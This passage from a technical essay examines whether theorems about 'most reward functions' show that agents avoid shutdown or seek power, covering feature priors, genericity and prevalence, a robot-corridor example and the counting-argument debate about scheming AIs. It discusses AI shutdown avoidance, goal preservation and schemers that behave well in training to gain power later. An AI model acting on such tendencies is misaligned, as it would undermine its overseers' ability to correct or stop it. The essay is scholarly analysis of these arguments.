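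*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) derives which features are best for a given prior over rewards. It proves that if rewards are white noise, the best use of given features, on average, is to find the weighted sum closest to the reward and act on it. Successor features therefore assume a prior even when nobody has chosen one.

Even the best features for a prior can be zero at almost every state. Suppose a patient agent can reach any state and stay there, but can use only one feature. Ollivier shows that under any Gaussian prior, including those that make rewards smooth, the best feature is nonzero at only two states. The agent compares the rewards at those states and goes to the better one. How often such an agent shuts down would therefore depend on whether shutdown is one of the two states. Ollivier suggests mixing Gaussian priors with sparse ones, such as rewards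 for reaching a random goal, but says it is unclear how much this would help.

Ollivier's *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that the same features are best whether the reward is white noise, a single random goal, or scattered over a random number of states. These features are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. When the environment is deterministic and the agent is patient, they vary slowly across it.

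The two results differ because the second applies to an agent that is heavily penalized for departing from a reference policy. Without the penalty, a random goal requires only features that distinguish states, while Gaussian rewards lead to the narrow features above. The proofs cover finitely many states, although Ollivier defines all three priors so that they have continuous limits. For example, the reward at a single goal state must be inversely proportional to that state's probability in the data, because an agent with slightly random movements would otherwise almost never collect it.

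In *SUAF*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) also keep the agent's starting policy fixed and ask which features best predict the delayed effects of its actions. They prove that the same k features are best both on average, for rewards drawn uniformly from a unit sphere, and for the worst reward in the unit ball. With 1,000 state-action pairs, a discount rate of 0.9, and discarded features with strengths (singular values) of 0.1 and 0.05, their formulas give a squared error of about 0.001 on average and 0.81 in the worst case. As the number of pairs grows, the average error tends to 0 if the strengths stay the same, but the worst-case error doesn't change. A low average error over random rewards therefore doesn't rule out a goal that the features miss almost entirely.

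Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, question the common practice of drawing weights uniformly from a sphere. They prove that the variance of returns across policies, averaged over such weights, equals the total variance of the policies' feature totals divided by the number of features. If the total variance is 1, the typical spread in returns is 0.5 with four features and 0.04 with 512. At a fixed tolerance of, say, 0.1, this smaller spread means that most policies, including many that shut down, would count as near-optimal for most weights, though it doesn't change which policy is best.

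Bendib and colleagues instead took the weights from recorded behaviour. For each stretch of a recorded path, they used the weight vector of fixed length that gives that stretch the highest reward. This raised performance by 20% on average across several environments and methods. However, weights drawn this way reflect what the recorded agents did, so permuting the features generally changes the distribution of the weights. The swap argument would then lack the invariance it needs. For example, if the recordings never included a shutdown, few of the sampled goals would reward shutting down, and an agent's tendency to keep running would come partly from the data.

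## Saying "most" without a probability distribution

Whether one draws reward functions from a Gaussian process or defines them by random feature weights, the meaning of "most" depends on the distribution. Mathematicians also use two notions of "most", genericity and prevalence, that don't require choosing a distribution. Both treat a property as typical if the exceptions are negligible, but they define "negligible" differently.

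### Generic and prevalent properties

Defining genericity requires a distance between reward functions. For example, two reward functions on a track are close if their rewards differ only slightly at every position. A set of reward functions is open if any function close enough to a member is also a member, and dense if every reward function has members arbitrarily close to it. A property is generic if it holds throughout some countable intersection of dense open sets.

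Suppose a patient agent can settle anywhere on the 1-metre track or the 4-metre track, and rewards vary continuously. Generically, the agent strictly prefers one of the tracks. The set of reward functions with a strict preference is open, because a small enough change can't close the gap between the tracks' highest rewards. It is also dense, because adding the same tiny reward everywhere on one track breaks any tie.

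Prevalence is a substitute for "with probability 1" on spaces that have no notion of volume. In *Prevalence* (1992), Hunt, Sauer and Yorke test a set of functions with a probe, which is a probability distribution confined to a compact set of functions, such as a line segment. A set is shy if some probe gives probability 0 to the set and to every shifted copy of it, made by adding one fixed function to all its members. A property is prevalent if its exceptions form a shy set.

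For the two tracks, we can use a probe that gives a reward of t along the whole long track and 0 on the short one, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When we add this probe to any fixed reward function, the tracks tie for at most one value of t, which has probability 0. Ties are therefore shy, and a strict preference is prevalent as well as generic.

Genericity and prevalence can also disagree. We can say that a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, has a gap at place n if its first n digits are followed by n zeros and some later digit is 1. A share 2^−n of all numbers has a gap at place n, so at most 2^−10 of them, about 0.1%, have one anywhere beyond place 10. These numbers still form a dense open set, because changing only distant digits can create a gap in any number. The same is true beyond place 100, place 1,000 and so on, so a generic number has gaps at infinitely many places.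 But the set of such numbers has length zero. On the line, a property is prevalent if the exceptions have length zero, so the prevalent property is to have gaps at only finitely many places.

Reward functions on a track provide another example. In *The Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions*, Fraser and Hyde (2011) compare how jagged typical continuous functions are, using the Hausdorff dimension of the graph, which is 1 for a smooth curve and at most 2 for any curve. The graph of a generic continuous function has dimension 1, and the graph of a prevalent one has dimension 2. How jagged most reward functions are therefore depends on which notion of "most" is meant.

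### The best behaviour in a fixed system

The closest worked-out comparison with power-seeking comes from ergodic optimisation. This field studies which long-run behaviour of a system that evolves by a fixed rule gives the highest average of a given reward function. A long-run behaviour is an invariant measure, which gives the share of time the system spends in each region.

A standard example is the doubling map on a circle of circumference 1. The system moves from position x to 2x, minus 1 if the result is 1 or more. This map is expanding, meaning that it pushes nearby points apart. Suppose the reward at x is sin(2πx), which is highest at x = 1/4. A system that starts there moves to 1/2 and then to 0, where it stays and earns nothing. Some loops do better:

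| Loop | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 0.441 |
| 1/15, 2/15, 4/15, 8/15 | 0.484 |
| 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31, 16/31 | 0.444 |

The four-point loop is the best possible behaviour. According to Jenkinson's survey *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems* (2017), every version of this reward function shifted around the circle has exactly one best behaviour, which is a loop for all shifts except a set of length zero. "Length" has its ordinary meaning here because the shifts form a one-dimensional family. To make "most" precise for all reward functions of a given kind, researchers have used genericity and prevalence instead.

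### Smoothness reverses the answer

For a generic continuous reward function on an expanding system like this one, the best behaviour is unique, and it spends a positive share of its time in every region, however small, instead of following a loop. Jenkinson credits the full theorem to Ian Morris and says that constructing an explicit reward function of this kind was still an open problem.

Contreras (2013), in *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit*, proved the opposite for Lipschitz reward functions, whose rewards change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. On any expanding system, the best behaviour is a single loop for an open and dense set of these functions.

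The answers differ because the two classes measure the distance between functions differently. Suppose a reward function's best behaviour is a short loop, and a much longer loop stays near the short one almost all the time but occasionally tours the whole circle. If the tours are rare enough, the longer loop's average reward is less than 0.001 below the short loop's. Adding 0.001 to the reward at each point of the longer loop, in spikes narrow enough to miss the short loop, then gives the longer loop the higher average. For continuous functions this is a small change, because only the height of the spikes matters. For Lipschitz functions steepness also matters, so the change can be large. A spike that falls from 0.001 to 0 over a distance of 0.00001 has a slope of 100.

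A separate argument shows why the best behaviour for a Lipschitz function usually can't visit every region:

1. On an expanding system, every Lipschitz reward function f has a companion function φ such that f(x) + φ(x) − φ(next state) never exceeds the best average.
2. Along any path the φ terms cancel, apart from the first and the last, so this rewriting leaves every long-run average unchanged.
3. The best behaviour must therefore spend all its time where the rewritten reward equals the best average.
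4. If it visited every region, the rewritten reward would be the same everywhere, and all behaviours would earn the same average. Only a negligible set of Lipschitz functions has this property.

Later work extended the result for Lipschitz functions from genericity to prevalence. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2025), in *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map*, proved that a loop is best for a prevalent set of reward functions in suitable spaces of analytic functions, when the map is also analytic. Hao, Koval and Li (2026), in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*, proved it for Lipschitz functions on systems of symbol sequences, where each step deletes the first symbol, as the doubling map does to a number's binary digits. They also showed that, for a prevalent set of these functions, the same loop stays best after any small enough change to the rewards.

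*Typical periodic optimization and freezing phase transition* (Jiang, Li and Sun, 2026) constructs a class of reward functions that must vary more gently than continuity requires but may vary more abruptly than the Lipschitz condition allows. This class contains an open set of functions whose only best behaviour follows a Fibonacci pattern that never repeats. Every generic set and every prevalent set is dense, so each includes some of these functions. Having a loop as the best behaviour is therefore neither generic nor prevalent in this class.

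Density alone would be too weak a notion of "most". According to *Ergodic optimization for continuous functions on non-Markov shifts* (2024), Shinoda proved that each function in some dense set of continuous functions has uncountably many best behaviours, although a generic continuous function has only one.

### How far this bears on power-seeking

These systems have no actions, so only the starting point varies, and the theorems optimise over all starting points. A power-seeking claim instead concerns what an agent does next from a fixed starting state. The theorems don't concern shutdown either. In an expanding system, nearby states move away from any state that the system never leaves, so such a state is a poor model of a shutdown state that an agent might enter.

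The results do show that a claim about most reward functions is incomplete until one specifies the class of functions. The three classes can share the same state space and dynamics and differ only in how rough the rewards may be. Yet the best behaviour for most functions is a loop in one class and a tour of every region in another. The finite theorems also rely on patient agents ending up in loops, which usually still happens for Lipschitz rewards on an expanding system but generically fails for continuous rewards.

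Jenkinson, Li and colleagues (2025) add choices in *Ergodic Optimization for Open Expanding Multi-valued Topological Dynamical Systems*, which studies systems where a state can have several possible successors. One example is a doubling map on the interval from 0 to 1 that also allows a move from x to 2x − 1/2 when x is between 1/4 and 3/4. The extra move lets the system alternate between 1/6 and 1/3, which raises the average from 0.484 to 0.866 when the reward is sin(2πx). They conjecture that a loop is the best behaviour for most Lipschitz functions, in both senses of "most", on expanding systems of this kind.

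*Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization* (Jenkinson, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that on any compact state space, the continuous reward functions with more than one best behaviour all lie on countably many hypersurfaces. These are thin slices of the space of functions, like the set of ties between two tracks. The theorem holds even when states have several successors, and it allows terminal states, so it applies to environments with a shutdown state. It implies that a patient agent that can choose its starting state usually has only one best long-run behaviour, but it doesn't show whether that behaviour is shutdown.

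### Why neither notion can rank regions

A generic version of "agents prefer the larger region" would mean that a generic reward function has its highest reward in the larger region, which is false for the two tracks. Take a reward function that rises to 1 in the middle of the short track, falls to 0 at its ends and is 0 everywhere else. If it changes by less than 0.4 at every position, the short track still has a reward above 0.6 and the long track has none above 0.4. The short track is therefore better on an open set of reward functions. Every generic set is dense, so it includes some of these functions, and preferring the long track isn't generic. Hunt and colleagues prove that prevalent sets are dense too, so it isn't prevalent either.

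The argument holds whatever the lengths of the tracks. Putting the peak on the long track instead shows that preferring the short track isn't typical either, and putting it at a shutdown state shows that avoiding shutdown is neither generic nor prevalent. The argument also holds if the class is restricted to Lipschitz or smooth functions, because functions that are close in those classes also have similar rewards at every position.

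The same problem arises for any two options when rewards are bounded. If option B is strictly better than option A for one reward function, B is also strictly better for every reward function close enough to that one, because small changes in the rewards change the values only slightly. So "A is at least as good as B" can be generic or prevalent only if it holds for every reward function in the class. Genericity adds nothing when inclusion already guarantees this, and otherwise it doesn't rank the options.

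Genericity and prevalence have the same limitation in finite environments, because they require the exceptions to be negligible. With independent uniform rewards in the eight-state environment, shutdown is best for a patient agent about 24% of the time, so avoiding shutdown is not prevalent. Avoiding it does satisfy the orbit sense of "most", which only requires that the exceptions in each orbit not outnumber the rest. Genericity and prevalence also can't express a result such as the 80% chance that a stationary Gaussian process gave to the longer of two distant regions.

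Prevalence also differs from probability 1 under a particular distribution. In the hall with two infinite rooms, if rewards are independent and uniform, shutdown is the best choice with probability 0. Adding 2 to the reward of shutdown in every reward function drawn raises that probability to 1. Prevalence requires the exceptions to have probability 0 after every such addition, including additions that strongly favour shutdown. Prevalence is therefore neutral between goals, but it can't support conclusions that depend on some goals being more likely than others.

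A modeller can make avoiding shutdown generic by narrowing the class of reward functions. Suppose the class contains only continuous functions that are 0 at shutdown and never negative on the tracks. The agent then strictly prefers some track to shutdown for every function except the one that is 0 everywhere. It therefore avoids shutdown for an open and dense set of functions, but only because the modeller excluded every function that favours shutdown.

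## One robot environment worked through under different choices

Genericity and prevalence can't be used to rank two regions, so a claim that agents prefer one region to another needs a probability distribution over reward functions. The claim also depends on the earlier choices about states, options and relabelings. A small environment shows how much each choice matters.

A robot stands at a junction. It can enter a 1-metre corridor or a 4-metre corridor and stay at any point there forever, or it can switch off permanently. It maximises its long-run average reward, so rewards during the walk don't matter and it chooses the option with the highest reward. The table gives the probability that each option has the highest reward and shows how it is calculated.

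| Assumptions | 4 m corridor | 1 m corridor | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grid, 10 cm: independent rewards | 40/51 = 78% | 10/51 = 20% | 1/51 = 2% |
| Even grid, 1 cm: independent rewards | 400/501 = 79.8% | 100/501 = 20.0% | 1/501 = 0.2% |
| Uneven sensor: 10 cm in the long corridor, 1 cm in the short one | 40/141 = 28% | 100/141 = 71% | 1/141 = 1% |
| Off states that record where the robot stopped, 1 cm grid | 400/1,000 = 40% | 100/1,000 = 10% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
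| Smooth rewards, correlation length 1 m (approximation) | 5/8 = 62.5% | 2/8 = 25% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Smooth rewards, very long correlation length (approximation) | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Reward proportional to position, random sign | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% | 0% |

### Counting positions

When rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the probability that an option is optimal is its share of the states where the robot can settle. On the 10-centimetre grid, the robot can settle in 40 states in the long corridor, 10 in the short corridor and the single "off" state.

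Turner and colleagues call independent uniform rewards the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that it assumes the least about the rewards by a standard measure. But each grid has its own maximum-entropy distribution, so this doesn't determine which grid to use. The probability that off is best is about ten times higher on the coarse grid than on the fine one.

Physicists face a similar problem when they search for a particle of unknown mass. The more masses they check, the more likely they are to find an impressive excess by chance, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews ways to correct for it. Tests on a coarse grid of masses are independent, but neighbouring tests on a fine grid overlap, so the chance of finding such an excess levels off as points are added. On the robot's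 even grid, neighbouring rewards stay independent however fine the grid is, so the probability for off keeps falling.

With the uneven sensor, the short corridor has more states than the long one, and the ranking given by the orbit theorems reverses. On the even grid, the long corridor contains four separate copies of the short one, so by Turner and Tadepalli's n-fold theorem, at least four times as many members of every orbit favour the long corridor as favour the short one. With the uneven sensor, the short corridor contains two copies of the long one, so at least twice as many members of every orbit favour the short corridor as favour the long one. Both results are correct for their own list of states, but installing a better sensor in the long corridor would change the ranking without changing the corridors.

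For the fourth row, suppose the robot can walk to any of the 500 positions and switch off there, and its reward may depend on where it stopped. Each of the 500 off states then pairs with the state of running at the same position, so switching off and staying on tie in every orbit. This tie only requires goals that depend on where the robot switches off, whereas Thorstad's Dreamland requires someone to build a new region for the robot.

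The probability for off depends on how finely those goals distinguish stopping places. If they distinguish them to the nearest 10 centimetres, there are 50 off states and the probability is 50/550, or 9%. If they distinguish only the two corridors, there are 2 off states and the probability is 2/502, or 0.4%.

### Smooth rewards

In the smooth rows, rewards vary continuously along each corridor, following a Gaussian process with the same average and variance everywhere. Rewards in the two corridors and the off state are independent of one another. The calculation treats a corridor of length L as 1 + L/ℓ independent draws, where ℓ is the correlation length. A corridor much shorter than ℓ has nearly the same reward throughout, so it counts as about one draw. At ℓ = 1 metre, the long corridor counts as 5 draws, the short one as 2 and off as 1.

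A shorter correlation length gives probabilities closer to those from the even grid. At ℓ = 10 centimetres there are 41, 11 and 1 draws, and the probabilities are 77%, 21% and 2%. Unlike on the grid, the spacing of the points at which a modeller calculates the rewards no longer affects the probabilities once it is well below ℓ.

The rule has a basis in the physics literature. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, treat a continuous search range as a number of independent regions plus a term for its edge. The reward in a corridor can exceed a level u in two ways. It is already above u at the start, or it rises through u somewhere along the way. Suppose rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²). Then

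P(highest reward > u) ≈ P(one draw > u) + (L / 2πℓ) × e^(−u²/2),

where the last term is the expected number of upward crossings of u. The right-hand side is an upper bound, and it becomes accurate when u is high enough for a second crossing to be unlikely.

Dividing the formula by the probability for one draw gives the effective number of draws. This number depends on u:

| Level u, in standard deviations | Effective number of draws |
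|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.61 L/ℓ |
| 2.15 | 1 + 1.00 L/ℓ |
| 3 | 1 + 1.31 L/ℓ |

The rule 1 + L/ℓ is therefore accurate at a level of about 2.15, but the best of eight draws is typically only about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The factor there is 0.74, so the rule counts too many draws for the corridors. A closer approximation, which uses the crossings at every level and roughly corrects for repeated ones, gives about 58%, 26% and 16% instead of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The order of the options stays the same, but off's share rises by about a quarter.

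For an exact answer, the modeller has to specify the whole covariance function, not just a correlation length, say how rewards in the two corridors and the off state depend on one another, and then find the distribution of the highest reward in each corridor. *Asymptotic formula for the tail of the maximum* (2013) notes that exact distributions of this kind are known in very few cases, and that for the rest there are bounds and approximations for high levels.

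Numerical methods can fill the gap. *Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes* describes a series that gives the distribution of the maximum for many smooth processes. The series is built from the average numbers of crossings, pairs of crossings and so on. *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization* (2011) replaces the continuous space with a finite set of points and approximates the probability that each point is the best one, because that probability has no closed formula even for a finite set.

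For the robot, simulation is simpler. Drawing 10,000 reward functions at points much closer together than ℓ and counting how often each option wins gives each probability with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Gross and Vitells wanted to avoid simulation because physicists need the probability of very rare excesses, which can take about ten million runs to estimate. None of the robot's options wins that rarely at ℓ = 1 metre.

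The assumption that the corridors are independent matters most when the correlation length is very long. Each corridor then has a nearly constant reward, so the two corridors and off are three equal draws, and each is best a third of the time. But if the corridors form a single line through the junction, one smooth reward function may cover both. They then have nearly the same reward, which leaves only two draws, one for the whole line and one for off, and off is best half the time. The best position on the line is almost always one of its two ends, so each corridor is best a quarter of the time.

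### A reward that rises along the line

In the last row of the first table, the two corridors form a line with the junction at 0, the far end of the long corridor at +4 and the far end of the short one at −1. The reward at position x is wx, where w is equally likely to be positive or negative, and off is always worth 0. The best position is the far end of the long corridor if w is positive and the far end of the short one if w is negative. Off is never the best choice, because one of the corridors always contains a positive reward.

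This is the simplest case of describing rewards by features, with position as the only feature. The long corridor's extra 3 metres don't make it more likely to be the better choice, because all the positions on one side of the junction are good or bad together.

The extra length raises the long corridor's average best reward, which is what POWER measures for a patient agent. If w is 1 or −1, the highest reward in the long corridor is 4 half the time and close to 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, compared with 0.5 for the short corridor. The long corridor therefore has four times as much POWER, but the robot is equally likely to enter either corridor.

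### What holds across the table

When off is a single state, it is never more likely to have the best reward than the two corridors together. In the grid, sensor and straight-line rows, off has the best reward with probability 2% or less. The probability is much higher with smooth rewards, because the corridors then offer few effectively independent chances of a better reward. The result that off rarely has the best reward therefore depends on the goals treating all ways of being off alike, and on the corridors either offering many separate chances of a high reward or always containing something better than off.

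The ranking of the corridors changes across the table. The long corridor ranks higher on the even grids, with recorded stopping places, and at a correlation length of 1 metre. The short corridor ranks higher with the uneven sensor, and the two tie in the last two rows. This is unsurprising, since neither corridor contains the other and Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of options by power can predict every random agent's choices.

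The long corridor's advantage is more secure when both corridors have independent smooth rewards with the same correlation length. The highest reward in its first metre has the same distribution as the highest reward in the short corridor, and the other 3 metres can only raise its maximum. The long corridor is therefore at least as likely as the short one to contain the higher reward, whatever the correlation length.

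### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one assumption in an earlier case. The figures in the smooth rows are again approximate, except at very long correlation lengths.

| Starting case | Change | 4 m corridor | 1 m corridor | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even grid, 10 cm, uniform rewards from 0 to 1 | Add 0.1 to the reward for off | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Even grid, 10 cm, uniform rewards from 0 to 1 | Discount rate of 0.99 per 10 cm step | 48% | 43% | 9% |
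| Smooth rewards, correlation length 1 m | Correlation length of 10 cm in the short corridor only | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| Smooth rewards, very long correlation length | One reward function covers both corridors | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reward proportional to position | Add a second feature for being on | 46% | 38% | 16% |

In the first row, off's reward is 0.1 higher than an ordinary draw. One time in ten this takes it above 1, the maximum for any corridor state, so the probability that off has the highest reward is 1/10 plus the usual 1/51. A small bonus for switching off, which a designer might well include, therefore has more effect here than the difference between the two grids.

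In the second row, the robot is no longer fully patient and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. It moves one state per step and earns nothing until it settles, so a state n steps away with reward x is worth 0.99^n × x. Rewards at the far end of the long corridor, 40 steps away, count for only two thirds of their value. Most of the long corridor's advantage disappears, even though many people would call this discount rate farsighted.

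The third row shows the same effect as the uneven sensor, but without a grid. The short corridor counts as 11 draws and the long one as 5.

In the last row, the robot also earns b wherever it settles in a corridor, and w and b are independent normal draws with mean 0 and equal variance. The robot switches off when b is negative enough to outweigh the reward from the best position. This could never happen with only the position feature, so the 0% for off came from leaving out goals that reward or penalise staying on.

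In practice, some researchers sample goals from recorded data. Ollivier's prior for a single random goal picks a goal state this way, and Frans and colleagues do the same with their goals. If the recordings contain 30 minutes in the short corridor and 10 minutes in the long one, the goal lies in the short corridor 75% of the time, compared with 20% if it is chosen uniformly by length.

Ollivier's smooth prior also depends on the data, because it penalises differences in reward between states that follow one another in the recordings. The correlation length therefore depends on how far the recorded robot moved in each step. In a corridor that the robot crossed slowly, rewards can change more from one metre to the next, so the corridor counts as more draws.

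Mixing several kinds of reward, as Frans and colleagues did, gives results between those of the individual kinds. For the corridors, an equal mixture of a goal chosen uniformly by length and a reward proportional to position gives 65% for the long corridor and 35% for the short one. Changing the proportions of the mixture moves the long corridor's share between 50% and 80%.

### A checklist for such claims

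Grosso and colleagues ask physicists to state which search range they used so that readers can judge whether the correction is suitable. Anyone making a claim about what most agents would do should likewise state each of the following choices.

1. **States.** Which situations count as different, and why? Check whether the goals distinguish more finely between the ways of staying on than between the ways of being off. Then split and merge states and see whether the answer changes.
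2. **Existence.** Does an optimal policy exist for the rewards in question? In the straight-line case, the robot has no best position if it can approach the end of a corridor but never reach it. If no optimal policy exists, the claim should give a tolerance and say how the result depends on it.
3. **Option measure.** Does "more options" mean inclusion, volume, empowerment or POWER? Check the units, coordinates or noise level that the measure relies on, and whether the claim concerns how much an option is worth or how often agents choose it.
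4. **Relabelings.** Which rearrangements of the states does the argument allow? Check that they preserve the dynamics and keep rewards measurable, and that the larger option contains a copy of the smaller one but not the reverse.
5. **Distribution.** What makes some reward functions more likely than others? The claim should specify the correlation length or the features, the reward for being off, and how these relate to the way the agent gets its goals.
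6. **Sensitivity test.** Does the conclusion survive a finer grid, a different correlation length, an extra feature, a lower discount rate and a small bonus for shutdown? Change one at a time, and report the range of probabilities along with the main figure.

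## What a result about most reward functions says about a real agent

Suppose a modeller works through the whole checklist and proves that staying on is optimal for 98% of reward functions, as on the robot's 10-centimetre grid. Someone then trains a real robot for that junction. Whatever the robot pursues comes from its training, not from the modeller's distribution over reward functions, so the 98% applies to it only if some further argument connects the training to that distribution.

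### Values that an agent could have had

Thorstad argues that the theorems do not supply this connection. An agent acts on its own values, not on relabelings of them, so facts about relabeled values are "motivationally inert". Thorstad suggests that the most natural use of such facts is as a claim about luck. On this reading, an agent that prefers shutdown could easily have ended up with relabeled values, most of which favour staying on, so if people train many similar agents, many of them will avoid shutdown.

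Thorstad tests this reasoning on a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Suppose a person values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, but it isn't plausible that they could easily have had the swapped values. Adding more possible crimes doesn't make this more plausible. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. With 99 possible crimes, a crime would have the highest value in 99% of the assignments, although the person's upbringing would be the same.

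In infinite environments with independent rewards, the probability that shutdown is best can fall to 0. If Thorstad is right, this reflects only how many outcomes are listed.

Thorstad also expects a superintelligent agent to conclude from even imperfect training that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That is a prediction about training, and the theorems are not evidence for or against it.

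Turner and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. They write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. They add that people do have such information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument. Results that ignore the designers show at most that designers should use some judgement.

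When the state space is infinite, there may be no way to weight all reward functions equally, so an "arbitrary" reward function has to mean one drawn from some distribution that the modeller chose. The claim that good reward functions are hard to specify doesn't depend on the number of states, but it needs evidence about designers.

### Three uses of a measure

People in this debate use a measure over reward functions as a statement of ignorance, as a forecast of what training yields, or as a description of the environment. The same figure means something different in each case:

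| Use | What "80% favour the long corridor" means | In an infinite space |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal should be 80% confident that it prefers the long corridor | No distribution is neutral, so the modeller has to defend a particular one |
| Forecast | Of many agents trained in a given way, about 80% will prefer the long corridor | A distribution exists, but researchers have to estimate it |
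| Structure | The long corridor is better under 80% of the ways of assigning rewards to states | Shares of an infinite orbit are undefined, but one option can still contain a copy of another |

The forecast still makes sense in infinite spaces because training is an actual random procedure. A neural network has finitely many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and usually processes the data in random order, so it produces each kind of trained network with some probability, even if the environment has infinitely many states. The forecast therefore doesn't need the missing infinite-dimensional volume. However, the swap argument requires the resulting distribution to stay the same when states are swapped, and nothing guarantees that.

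Thorstad objects to the inference from the structural results to predictions about real agents. The objection doesn't challenge the results themselves, and the same inference is disputed in a wider debate about AI.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting such schemers is that many goals would motivate scheming and only a few specific goals would make a system behave well for its own sake, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many goals that lead to scheming are a reason to give it substantial weight, though he admits that this version is "not especially principled".

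Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post on the AI Optimists blog. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions gets even half of the other sums right. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but trained networks generalise to them.

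This example is finite, and a uniform distribution over the functions exists, but it is a very bad forecast. So counting goals can mislead even in finite spaces. Training also succeeds even though bad networks are available. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. These networks are often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

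Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour one over another. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes, as in Bertrand's paradox about random chords of a circle. Assigning equal probability to all of a die's possible orientations, rather than to its six faces, would wrongly predict that dice often come to rest on a corner.

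The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the indifference principle only to the variables that explain the others. This would justify counting goals if an AI system stored its goal in a separate component that directed everything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a component, and they treat goals as descriptions of behaviour. Belrose later commented that this objection is a fallback, because the counting argument already fails if the indifference principle is invalid. For a trained network, Huemer's restriction would place the distribution over the weights and training data that explain the behaviour, instead of over reward functions. A network has finitely many weights, but a uniform distribution over their values still depends on how one describes them.

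Several critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so counting settings instead of functions predicts that networks generalise. One critic agreed that "you always need some kind of measure" and argued that most goals differ from human values under every reasonable measure. Another commenter asked what the counting adds once the measure determines everything.

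This commenter gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. The bias has infinitely many possible values, and almost all of them are wrong. But if one starts with a uniform distribution over them, then after the tosses the bias is about 95% likely to lie between 0.57 and 0.63. The number of other possible values doesn't weaken this conclusion.

The commenter also pointed to an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though a huge number of other rules would also have fitted those levels.

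*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, applies Bertrand's paradox directly to goals and concludes that "random" has no meaning without a sampling process. A reader objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless specific information were built into the space. The post's author replied that this objection is a counting argument about counting arguments. There are infinitely many possible spaces, so "almost any" needs its own measure, which raises the same difficulty as a distribution over distributions of reward functions.

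The author draws a comparison with evolution, where most DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author accepts that such counts are some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how people train AI systems. This is more defensible than calling them no evidence, since someone who knew nothing about training would have no better guide than a rough count.

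### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a measure can represent ignorance. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that assigns a number to each of finitely many ways the world could turn out. The agent's desires count as random if these numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.

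Under these conditions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, for any two acts with different expected consequences. Reflecting every desire around the average, so that a value 3 above it becomes 3 below, reverses the ranking of the two acts, and the reflected desires are as probable as the originals. This argument doesn't rearrange states, and it extends to infinite spaces. It holds for any two fixed policies with finite values if reflection leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged, as it does for a Gaussian process with the same average reward everywhere.

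So under such a distribution, shutdown has even odds of being better than any single alternative plan. It is usually suboptimal only because the agent can choose the best of many plans.

Gallow finds three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** Suppose desires are normally distributed and two acts have certain outcomes, while a third leads to one of 100 equally likely worlds. The third act's expected value is an average of 100 independent numbers, so it is rarely extreme. It is best about 25% of the time, and each of the others about 37%.
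- **Keeping one's desires.** In a simple case, the agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. If the values of the outcomes have the same distribution, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3, because it then gets the better of two draws instead of a single one.
- **More choices later.** If the agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, it waits 90% of the time.

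Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. A bias towards more choices can even work against survival. Suppose the agent can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play, because most plans begin with playing.

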